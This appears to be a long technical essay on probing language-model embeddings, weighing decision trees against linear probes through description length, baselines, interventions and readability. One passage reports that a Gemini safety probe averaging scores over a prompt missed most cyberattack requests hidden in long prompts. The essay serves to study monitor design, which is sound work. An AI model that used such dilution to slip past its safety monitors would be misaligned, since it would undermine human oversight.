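Description length offers a way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, so she sends him a classifier first and then the information he still needs to correct its predictions. The total is

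bits for the classifier − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A complicated classifier is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it costs to send.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's word embeddings, which contain no context, their probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones 163, because the random tags needed a much larger classifier. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher on the random tags eight times, but their description length was never shorter.

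A small tree is easy to price. Take 1,000 balanced yes/no labels and embeddings with 768 coordinates. Without a classifier, the labels cost 1,000 bits. Alice and Bob could agree on these prices for a tree:

- One bit for each node, to mark it as a split or a leaf.
- For each split, log₂ 768 ≈ 9.6 bits to name the coordinate and 4 bits to choose one of 16 thresholds.
- For each leaf, 4 bits for the proportion of positives, in sixteenths.

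A split therefore takes about 14.6 bits to encode, and a leaf takes 5. Suppose a tree with three leaves misclassifies one example in eight in every leaf, and a tree with 32 leaves misclassifies one in sixteen. Each label then takes 0.544 bits to encode with the smaller tree and 0.337 bits with the larger one.

| Tree | Bits for the tree | Bits for 1,000 labels | Total | Total with 10,000 labels |
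|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leaves | 44 | 544 | 588 | 5,480 |
| 32 leaves | 612 | 337 | 949 | 3,985 |

With 1,000 examples, the larger tree's extra accuracy saves fewer bits than its extra splits add. With 10,000 examples and the same error rates, it saves more bits than the splits add, because the savings grow with the number of examples while the number of bits needed to send the tree stays the same.

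The result depends on how many bits are counted for describing the classifier. If a researcher first uses the labels to cut the 768 coordinates down to 20, naming one takes only 4.3 bits, but Alice's total should also include the bits for the selection, because it used the labels. The count for a linear probe's weights similarly depends on their precision. Voita and Titov's "online code" avoids these choices by never sending the classifier. Alice sends a small block of labels uncompressed, both people fit the same kind of classifier to it, and she uses that classifier to compress the next block. They refit after every block. Trees and linear probes can both use this code, and whichever learns faster from few examples gets the shorter total. Trees need one adjustment, because a leaf with only positive examples would assign a probability of zero to a negative one, which would then take infinitely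 many bits to encode. Adding one imaginary example of each class to every leaf prevents this.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Another option is to report a curve of accuracy against simplicity instead of one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, train probes of many sizes and keep those that no other probe beats on both measures. They show that either measure is misleading by itself. The most accurate probe shows how much information the sentence contains, as before. The simplest probes often did best when the embedding was only a code for the word's identity, which would imply that BERT's embeddings encode less grammar than word identities do.

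Different kinds of probe can be compared on one scale of complexity by retraining each probe on shuffled labels and measuring its accuracy on those same labels. The better a probe fits labels that have no pattern, the more complex it is. Unlike a control task, this method shuffles the labels of individual tokens, so the same word can have different labels in different places. It works for a tree of any size and for a linear probe with any number of non-zero weights. If a tree has a higher held-out score than every linear probe of similar complexity, it captures something that those linear probes don't.

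*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira et al., 2021) recommends plotting selectivity as well as accuracy against the classifier's complexity. If accuracy keeps rising with complexity while selectivity starts to fall, the extra accuracy may come from memorising. For trees, the number of leaves can serve as the measure of complexity.

An easy task can hide the difference between good and bad embeddings at every point on the curve. A lookup table of each word's usual tag gets 86% of English parts of speech right, according to *Pareto Probing*. On full grammatical parsing, which depends on the whole sentence, BERT clearly outperformed fastText.

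### Untrained models, surface features and new sources

An untrained copy of the model has the same architecture but random weights, so a probe's score on it shows how much of the result doesn't depend on what the model learned. That score can be surprisingly high. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but replaced everything above them with random matrices. A probe for grammatical relations reached 90.3% on the first random layer, compared with 94.0% on the trained one. The description lengths differed more clearly, at 103 kilobits for the random layer and 80 for the trained one. For a tree, this check means repeating the whole procedure on the untrained copy, including the choice of coordinates. Neuron 2760 in the copy doesn't correspond to neuron 2760 in the trained model, so reusing the old splits would produce a low score whether or not the original result depended on training.

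A second baseline uses only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict what kinds of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes were right 79.09% of the time, while three classifiers using word counts, short phrases or general-purpose sentence embeddings were right about 62% of the time. The probes had evidently picked up more than wording. By contrast, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen3-1.7B that seemed to predict which questions from before the model's knowledge cutoff the model would answer correctly, but most of the probe's lead disappeared when the baseline used features of the prompt instead of always guessing the more common outcome.

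Trees allow a more direct version of this test. An analyst can add text length, the number of answer options and similar features to the data as extra coordinates. If CART puts text length at the root, the reader can see the shortcut immediately, whereas a linear probe would spread it over hundreds of weights.

Data from a new source can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to list, and so can a type of example held out from the same collection. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in the text a model is reading, leaves one type of error out of the training data and tests on that type. For a tree, it helps to record each leaf's accuracy on the new data, because one bad leaf can account for the whole drop in accuracy.

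### A perfect score that proved little

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe with a perfect but misleading score in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three test collections, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

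Each type of reasoning came from a different collection of questions, so "deductive" and "from the first collection" were the same label. Abductive questions had two possible answers and the others had four, so a tree with one split on the number of possible answers could get two thirds of the labels right without using the model. Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3% accuracy for a logistic regression on this number. Always guessing one class would achieve the same accuracy, which suggests that the fit went wrong.

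They then used a regression to predict each embedding from the question's collection, the number of options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the whole result.

The experiment shows that 100% accuracy was no evidence for separate kinds of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model lacks them. The labels coincide exactly with the collections, so subtracting everything that the collection predicts gives all three classes almost the same average embedding. A linear probe can't beat guessing when the averages are equal, so the score would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this subtraction may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and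 length in future work.

A decision tree wouldn't fix the flaw in the design. It might beat guessing on the adjusted embeddings, since classes with equal averages can still differ in spread, but those differences could also come from format. The solution is to use data with several types of reasoning in one format and several formats for each type.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried to change the model's reasoning by adding the difference between two classes' average embeddings. The model then answered 40.0% of previously wrong questions correctly, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. But with at most 15 questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

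### Moving an embedding across a split

All of these checks concern what a classifier can read from an embedding. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the embedding and run the remaining layers. For a coordinate that measures how far the embedding extends along a direction u of length 1, this formula sets it to a new value c:

h′ = h + (c − u·h)u

The part of the embedding orthogonal to u stays the same. If the coordinate is a neuron, the researcher changes its activation instead and lets the rest of the feed-forward block run as usual.

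A tree makes more specific predictions than a linear probe about what should happen next. The invented tree for French from the start gives the answer "French" when coordinate 12 is above 0.4 and coordinate 7 is not above 1.1. The linear probe beside it was sigmoid(2x₁₂ − x₇ − 0.5). Suppose the researcher makes these changes and measures how likely the model is to continue in French:

| Change | Other coordinate | Tree's prediction | Change in the linear probe's score before the sigmoid |
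|---|---|---|---|
| x₇ from 0.2 to 1.5 | x₁₂ = 0.9 | French becomes less likely | −1.3 |
| x₇ from 0.2 to 1.5 | x₁₂ = 0.1 | No change | −1.3 |
| x₁₂ from 0.9 to 0.3 | x₇ = 0.2 | French becomes less likely | −1.2 |
| x₁₂ from 1.6 to 1.0 | x₇ = 0.2 | No change | −1.2 |

The first two rows test whether the effect of coordinate 7 depends on coordinate 12, as the tree's branches imply. The last two test the threshold with two changes of the same size, only one of which crosses 0.4. If both changes affect the model equally, it uses the coordinate, but not in the way the tree does.

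Any large enough change to an embedding can disturb a model, so pushes along random directions are a necessary control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes comparing pushes along a direction that separates languages with random pushes of exactly the same length. It also describes an intervention that sets only the embedding's position along that direction to the average.

#### Why thresholds are awkward

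If a tree splits on a coordinate at 0.4, moving that coordinate from 0.41 to 0.39 changes the tree's answer but will hardly change the language model's output. A fairer test is to move the coordinate to a value typical of the other branch, such as the median there, or to try a range of values and plot the model's response. A steep change near 0.4 supports the tree, a steady slope supports the linear probe, and a steep change at 0.8 suggests that the tree has the right coordinate but the wrong threshold.

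But a larger step is more likely to produce an embedding that no real text would. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, for example, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers with a mean between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same distribution. As the mean changed, the embeddings moved along a curve. Pushing an embedding in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 moved the predictions to around 500 on the way, but also made them much more spread out. Following the curve instead changed the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

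Changing one coordinate to cross a split also moves the embedding in a straight line, which may take it off the curve where real embeddings lie. An odd response from the model could therefore mean that the split is wrong or that the new embedding is unrealistic. Copying several coordinates from the embedding of a real text in the other branch keeps the new embedding more realistic, but no longer isolates one split. Running both tests is sensible, since agreement between them is much stronger evidence than either result alone.

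#### When nothing happens

A split that has no effect on the output may still matter to the model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how sensitive four language models are to small changes in the residual stream. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the dimensions. These directions varied with the context, so a coordinate can affect the output in one sentence but not in another.

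The text also limits what an intervention can achieve. While the output stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by interventions went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%. A test of the French tree should therefore use sentences that could plausibly continue in French, such as a line from a bilingual conversation. It should also follow the output for several tokens, since an intervention may not affect the next token.

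Directions that detect a concept well often have little effect on the model's output. Shafran and Geva found that linear probe directions affected the output only 37.6% more than random directions did. When they restricted the probes to directions that the model is sensitive to, the probes' median effect on the output increased by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and their accuracy at detecting concepts fell by only 3%. The same restriction could apply to the directions that a tree splits on, though the study didn't include trees.

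#### When the test is too easy to pass

A positive result can also mislead if the coordinates come from a powerful classifier. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined tests that replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another input, then compare the new output with what a proposed algorithm would produce. They used a flexible non-linear function to transform the state before the swap and reversed the transformation afterwards. The outputs matched the algorithm 100% of the time, even in language models with random weights that couldn't do the task. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted function of this kind can match any network to any algorithm.

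A decision tree that splits on neurons or fixed directions has much less room to create the result itself, because it can't reshape the embedding before the test. If the tree splits on the outputs of a neural network trained for the purpose, that network can reshape the embedding, so the result may again describe the classifier. In that case the researcher should repeat the entire search and the intervention on an untrained copy of the model, where a real finding about the trained model should disappear.

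## Accuracy and readability: what has been measured

A linear probe on a full embedding may have thousands of weights, while a small decision tree has a handful of splits. Researchers have hardly measured how much accuracy is lost by using the tree instead. Most published tests on language models use ensembles of many trees, and several include no linear probe on the same vectors. The ensembles' accuracy is still a rough upper limit for a single small tree, which seldom beats hundreds of trees on the same coordinates.

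### Boosted trees and linear probes on the same vectors

In the cleanest comparison, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026), Li, Ma and Wang fitted several classifiers to the same hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, taken about 70% of the way through the model. In an open recall task, the model had to name the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique, and the classifiers predicted whether it had made the number up. In a multiple-choice task on cybersecurity, they predicted whether it had picked the wrong answer.

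| Classifier | AUC, open recall | AUC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.944 | 0.829 |
| The same, wider search for the penalty | 0.948 | 0.829 |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 0.933 | 0.803 |
| Small neural network | 0.933 | 0.783 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.959 | 0.809 |

Boosted trees scored about 0.01 higher than the best linear probe on open recall and about 0.02 lower on multiple choice. The multiple-choice task had only 1,750 examples, compared with 8,664 for open recall, which may have lowered the trees' score, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

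Even the small lead on open recall may come from memorising, as boosted trees may be better than a linear probe at recognising numbers from the training data. The label depends on whether the number exists in the catalogue, and the same number could appear in both the training and test data. A classifier given only the numbers, without hidden states, had an AUC of 0.983. Testing the trees and the probe on numbers that never occur in the training data would settle whether memorising explains the lead.

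Changing the vectors helped more than changing the classifier. When Li and colleagues put each catalogue number into a separate statement about whether it exists and used the hidden states from that statement, the AUC rose to 0.978. They also combined the original hidden states with evidence from the model's output, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. With these combined inputs, the boosted trees no longer outperformed the better-tuned linear probe, and both reached 0.991.

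### Tuning and luck

A poorly tuned linear probe can produce a larger gap than the one on open recall. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to tell factual from hallucinated answers in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets of prewritten answers. Logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty had an average AUC of 0.952. A neural network's AUC was within 0.002 of that of logistic regression on every combination of model and dataset, and none of twelve more elaborate designs beat logistic regression.

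Without the penalty, the linear probe's AUC fell to 0.928. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, making the penalty a thousand times stronger than a common default raised the AUC from 0.935 to 0.957. Someone comparing a non-linear classifier with the default probe could have mistaken that 0.022 difference for evidence of non-linear structure.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal is mostly a shift between the average vectors of the two classes. A text's position along the line between the averages gave an AUC of 0.834 by itself. When they removed that direction, detection fell to 0.499, but this is weak evidence. Removing the direction makes the class averages equal, so a linear classifier fails whether or not a non-linear signal remains. The linear probe and the neural network performed similarly, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

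The result may not extend to answers the model writes itself. In a small pilot, the direction learned from prewritten answers had an AUC of 0.477 on the model's own answers. Lee and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Liang and Wang, in which neural-network probes beat linear ones at identifying individual hallucinated tokens.

A neural-network probe can end up with different weights depending on its random starting point, whereas logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 random starts for each design. Choosing the start with the lowest validation loss, rather than a typical one, lowered the test loss (a weighted error rate) by 0.008 on average across designs and by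 0.003 for the median design.

The choice of design mattered much more, with a test loss of 0.064 for a typical linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. Much of this improvement seems to come from how the probes combine tokens, which has little to do with whether they are linear. The linear probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt, so a short request hidden in a very long prompt barely changed the result, and the probe missed 99% of such attacks. A linear probe that used the highest moving average of its scores instead missed fewer than 2%, but its false alarms on ordinary long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%.

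Kramár and colleagues didn't test trees, but their results suggest that a comparison between a tree and a linear probe should combine tokens in the same way for both and allow both the same number of attempts. Reporting the best of 100 forests against a single linear probe would favour the forest.

### Knowledge Trees

The largest reported advantage for trees comes from an older study. Saltykov (2023), in *Knowledge Trees*, tested 42 classifiers on DistilBERT, a small transformer with six layers. Each classifier had to recognise 32 grammatical roles in English sentences, such as subject or object, one role at a time. The 42 classifiers were 21 methods, 15 of them versions of gradient boosting, each applied to two kinds of input. One was the output h of the fifth layer. The other was that output multiplied by a matrix from the fourth layer's feed-forward block:

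z = W₁h

Boosted trees on z made between 9% and 54% fewer errors than logistic regression on h, depending on which roles Saltykov included. A 54% reduction would lower a probe's error rate from 10% to 4.6%.

Saltykov calls the entries of z "knowledge neurons", but they aren't the activations of any neurons in DistilBERT. The formula leaves out the bias and the non-linear function φ, and it applies the fourth layer's matrix to the fifth layer's output. Each entry is just a weighted sum of the numbers in h. A linear probe with weights v on z gives the score

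v·(W₁h) = (W₁ᵀv)·h

which a linear probe on h can also give. So z contains nothing that the linear probe lacked. For a tree the change is much bigger, because a split on one entry of z is an oblique split on h. The matrix supplies 3,072 ready-made directions, and the tree only has to choose among them.

| | Layer output h | Projections z |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | The baseline | Never among the best classifiers |
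| Boosted trees | About as good as the baseline | 9–54% fewer errors |

Neither the trees nor the new coordinates were enough alone. The fairest way to measure what the trees added would be to compare boosted trees with logistic regression, both on z, but Saltykov doesn't report the size of that difference. It is also unclear whether the directions have to come from the model. Repeating the experiment with a random matrix of the same size would show this.

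Several choices probably inflate the percentages. Each percentage is the largest significant gain by any boosted version, and the 54% applies only to roles with a medium amount of data on which logistic regression had an accuracy below 98%. Saltykov also used logistic regression with a standard library's default settings, and Lee and colleagues' results show how much a weak penalty can hurt performance. To balance the classes, Saltykov duplicated positive examples. For indirect objects, one of the rarest roles, 49 training examples became about 1,260 rows. Because the software counts rows, a leaf with 26 copies of one word appears to have strong support.

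Ensembles of single-split trees did surprisingly well, ranking among the best classifiers in four of the five groups of roles. Such an ensemble is an additive model, so it can't use interactions between entries of z. Most of the gain over the linear probe may therefore come from letting each entry have a nonlinear effect. A support vector machine, which can also draw curved boundaries, was among the best in two groups when applied to the plain layer output.

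CatBoost, the program that produced most of the best results, builds 1,000 trees by default, so the classifier is hard to read even though each tree is tiny.

### Forests without a linear baseline

Two studies from 2024 show that tree ensembles can extract a good deal of information from a language model, but neither shows that they extract more than a linear probe would.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, used gradients instead of activations. For each neuron in Llama2-7B, they estimated how much a small change in its activation would raise or lower the probability of each possible answer to a multiple-choice question. They used the answer with the largest gradient as that neuron's feature. They trained a forest of 100 trees with no depth limit on these features for 22 tasks, and compared it with two methods that count one vote from each selected neuron.

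The forest scored exactly 100% on 8 of the 22 tasks when the prompts contained no worked examples, and on 8 when they did. Some of these scores are hard to believe. One task is to guess a customer's star rating from the text of a product review, and customers don't use stars consistently enough for anyone to be right every time. A forest of unlimited depth usually scores close to 100% on its own training data, so those tests may have included training examples.

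Of the other 14 tasks, the forest beat both voting methods on 13 without worked examples and on 10 with them. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons work together to represent skills. A linear probe could have tested this explanation, because it gives reliable neurons more weight but doesn't model interactions between neurons. If it had matched the forest, unequal weights would have been enough to explain the result. The forests would be no easier to read than a linear probe, since each used between about 12,000 and 114,000 neurons.

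Gan, Galanti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling*, mainly tested whether trees could replace a transformer. They trained boosted trees to predict the next word of a children's story from an average of the previous words' vectors. GPT-4 graded the stories from an ensemble with about 300,000 nodes higher than those from a transformer with a million parameters.

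They also trained boosted trees on vectors from GPT-2 for four reasoning tasks, such as evaluating "not (True) and (True)". The trees averaged 77.4% accuracy with the model's output vectors and 63.2% with its starting vectors, which don't depend on context. Each task had only 50 test examples, but a difference of 14 points over four tasks is probably too large to be chance. It shows that GPT-2's layers make the answers easier for trees to find, as Alain and Bengio's deeper layers did for linear probes, but not that trees are needed to find them.

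### Trees on fine-tuned embeddings

Single trees have come close to a transformer's own accuracy, but only after fine-tuning. In PEACH, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on nine text-classification datasets, then trained trees on the resulting document embeddings. These results show the range:

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuned model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews (SST2) | 0.932 | 0.938 |
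| RoBERTa, news topics (BBCNews) | 0.959 | 0.947 |
| BERT, types of question (TREC) | 0.870 | 0.978 |
| XLNet, film reviews (MR) | 0.879 | 0.790 |
| ELMo, film reviews (MR) | 0.751 | 0.510 |
| ELMo, newsgroup topics (20ng) | 0.537 | 0.164 |

With RoBERTa, the tree's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the model's on eight of the nine datasets. The large improvement for BERT on question types is probably due to a poor baseline, since the other three transformers scored 0.938 to 0.972 on the same data. With ELMo, the recurrent model that Hewitt and Liang probed, the tree did no better than chance on one film-review dataset.

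Fine-tuning makes the task much easier for a tree. It adjusts the whole network until a simple output stage can predict the label from the document vector, which tends to push the classes far apart. When the classes form tight, distant clusters, almost any classifier can separate them, and a tree may need only a few splits. On the MR film reviews, Cao and colleagues got their best score by first passing the embeddings through a second neural network, also trained on the labels. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a tree could find a property that nobody trained the model to predict.

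They also didn't fit a separate linear probe to the same vectors, and trees with up to 95 levels may be too deep for anyone to follow.

### What the judges preferred

Cao and colleagues are unusual in having asked people to judge their trees. They had 26 computer science students compare explanations of 75 texts and choose the one they trusted more in each pair. Each pair contained an explanation from the paper's method, PEACH, and one from either LIME, which scores the words in a text by their effect on the classifier's prediction, or Anchor, which looks for a few words that are enough to determine that prediction. The students chose PEACH in 84.6% to 96.1% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the rival method, and they largely agreed with one another.

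At each node of the tree, the judges saw a word cloud of the 100 most distinctive words in the documents that reach that node. Word clouds are easy to look at, and several judges liked being able to see the whole path to a decision. But a word cloud describes the documents at a node, not the test that sorts them, which might be whether the average of 30 embedding dimensions exceeds 0.2. A different test on different dimensions would produce identical word clouds if it sorted the documents the same way.

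The judges also never had to predict what the tree would do. People can trust an explanation without understanding it, and an attractive picture may encourage that trust.

### Measuring readability

The simplest measures of readability only require counting:

- The number of leaves, which is also the number of separate rules in the tree.
- The average number of questions per example. In a three-leaf tree where 60% of examples stop at the first question and the rest need two, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.
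- The number of distinct coordinates. A tree that splits three times on one neuron leaves only one neuron to interpret.

A tree can score well on all three measures and still be meaningless to a reader, because a rule like "dimension 12 is above 0.4" is short but uninformative. Three further measures address this problem.

One measure is the share of coordinates whose meaning has been tested. Someone describes each coordinate, and a second person or a language model uses the description to predict which new texts will push the coordinate's value past the tree's threshold. The test should use that threshold because a neuron's meaning can depend on it, as with the *Titanic* neuron.

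Another measure is stability, or how often a method picks the same embedding dimensions when the training texts change. Lee and colleagues identified the 20 most useful dimensions in each fold of a cross-validation, and only 4 appeared in every fold.

The most direct measure of readability is whether people can predict the classifier's output. Giving them the coordinates' values mostly tests whether they can follow instructions. They also have to understand what the coordinates mean if they are given only the text and the written tree.

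Judges can do well on this test without using the tree. If a tree for detecting French is right 90% of the time, a judge who reads French and ignores the tree will also predict its output correctly 90% of the time. It is therefore better to count only texts that the tree gets wrong, or to compare the judges with a second group that never sees the tree. It is also useful to ask judges how the tree's output would change after a specific edit to the text.

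#### Three classifiers compared

Suppose that three classifiers all use an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, and that each tree in the forest has 100 leaves:

| | Three-leaf tree | Linear probe | Forest of 500 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | 2 splits | 4,096 weights and a constant | 49,500 splits |
| Work for one answer | 1 or 2 questions | 4,096 multiplications | About 3,500 questions |
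| Effect of raising one coordinate by 0.1 | None, unless it crosses a threshold | Always the same change in the score | Hard to know without running the forest again |

The tree is the only one of the three that a person can apply by hand. But the linear probe is simpler than one might expect from its 4,096 weights, because each coordinate's effect does not depend on the values of the others. The weights also form a single direction, which a reader can study by collecting the texts that lie furthest along it. The tree has two coordinates to study this way, and the forest probably has thousands.

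Leask and Al Moubayed shortened linear probes by rewriting their directions as weighted sums of as few as ten of the model's activations, with no loss of performance. A reader could then look at ten examples with their weights. For someone who needs the accuracy of a full linear probe, this may be a better way to get a readable classifier than using a tree.

A forest is the hardest of the three to read, and in the comparisons above, ensembles were at most slightly more accurate than a well-tuned linear probe on the same vectors. Unless that difference matters in practice, a forest is more useful for checking whether the linear probe missed any structure.

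### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people do not always have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

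Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Many small trees do fit ordinary tabular data about equally well, since Babbar and colleagues found up to 850 near-optimal trees for a single dataset.

But Rudin makes the claim about structured data with meaningful features, such as a court record, where people chose what each column would hold. No one chose the dimensions of an embedding this way, so a single dimension may not mean anything. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates, a simple and accurate rule exists, but a small tree that splits on those coordinates can't express it. For images and other raw data, Rudin recommends designing the network to be interpretable from the beginning.

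Evidence from hidden states suggests that keeping a tree small enough to read can substantially reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues needed about 200 of roughly 4,000 dimensions to reach 98.3% of the linear probe's full AUC. A tree with eight leaves can use at most seven dimensions, one for each split.

With better inputs, a readable classifier can be as accurate as a less readable one. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes classifiers that predict whether a model's answers to trivia questions are hallucinated. Their inputs have obvious meanings: the model's token probabilities and how often words from the question and answer occur in its training data. A three-level decision tree and a neural network both reached 78.1% accuracy. The hope is that SAE latents or concept scores can provide such inputs for embeddings, although probes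 on latents have seldom beaten probes on the raw vectors.

A tree can be large even when all its inputs are meaningful. Gan and colleagues prove that a tree needs 2ⁿ leaves to decide whether an odd number of n yes/no facts are true. Every path has to check all n facts, because changing any one of them changes the right answer. Ten facts require 1,024 leaves, although a person can state the rule in one sentence, so the number of leaves isn't always a good measure of how simple a rule is for a person. A small tree is enough if it is applied to one fact at a time and the running answer from each step is an input to the next.

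### Choosing a tree from a curve

Since the cost varies so much, it makes sense to measure it for each property and layer. The best way is to fit trees of many sizes and plot their scores on held-out texts against the number of leaves. These invented figures show a common shape, with scores based on 1,700 texts:

| Leaves | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71.0% |
| 3 | 79.5% |
| 4 | 81.2% |
| 8 | 83.1% |
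| 16 | 83.6% |
| 32 | 82.4% |
| 64 | 80.9% |

The tree with 16 leaves has the highest score, but its lead over the tree with eight is within the noise. With 1,700 independent texts, an accuracy of 83.6% has a standard error of

√(0.836 × 0.164 / 1,700) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

Breiman and his co-authors suggested choosing the smallest tree whose score is within one standard error of the best. The cut-off is 83.6 − 0.9 = 82.7%, so the rule selects the tree with eight leaves. A researcher could instead choose the tree with three leaves, which has two splits instead of seven but scores another 3.6 points lower. The chosen tree's final score should come from test texts that were not used to choose it.

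The plot is much more useful with horizontal lines showing the accuracy of other classifiers. If the full linear probe scores 88%, the tree with eight leaves scores 4.9 points lower. If a logistic regression on the tree's own seven coordinates scores 81%, the tree beats it by 2.1 points, so its thresholds and branches improve accuracy. If the logistic regression scored 83% instead, nearly all the tree's accuracy would come from its choice of coordinates. A third line for boosted trees would show whether a non-linear classifier of any size can beat the linear probe.

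In the trivia study, with token probabilities as the only inputs, trees with three levels reached 77.3% accuracy and trees with seven levels 75.8%. A neural network reached 77.6% and a single threshold 76.2%. The scores varied by about two points between runs, so none of these differences is convincing. By the same reasoning as Breiman's rule, the single threshold is the best choice because it is the simplest of these models.

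### A readable classifier is not a readable model

Cao and colleagues write that PEACH "faithfully explains the pretrained models' reasoning". Their accuracy figures can't support this, because two classifiers can be similarly accurate and still disagree on many texts. On the film reviews in SST2, RoBERTa misclassified about 6.8% and the tree about 6.2%. If their errors didn't overlap, they would disagree on 13% of the reviews. Reports of a tree meant to explain a model should include how often the two agree on new texts, especially those the model gets wrong.

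Even perfect agreement would leave most of the model unexplained, because the tree's rules start from an embedding the network has already computed and don't show how the network computed it. If a split tests whether a latent for French is active, the reader learns that the layer separates French from other languages, but not which words indicated French or how the earlier layers combined them.

The model may not use the tree's rule, so before using the tree to explain the model, one still has to change the coordinates the tree splits on and check whether the model's output changes accordingly.
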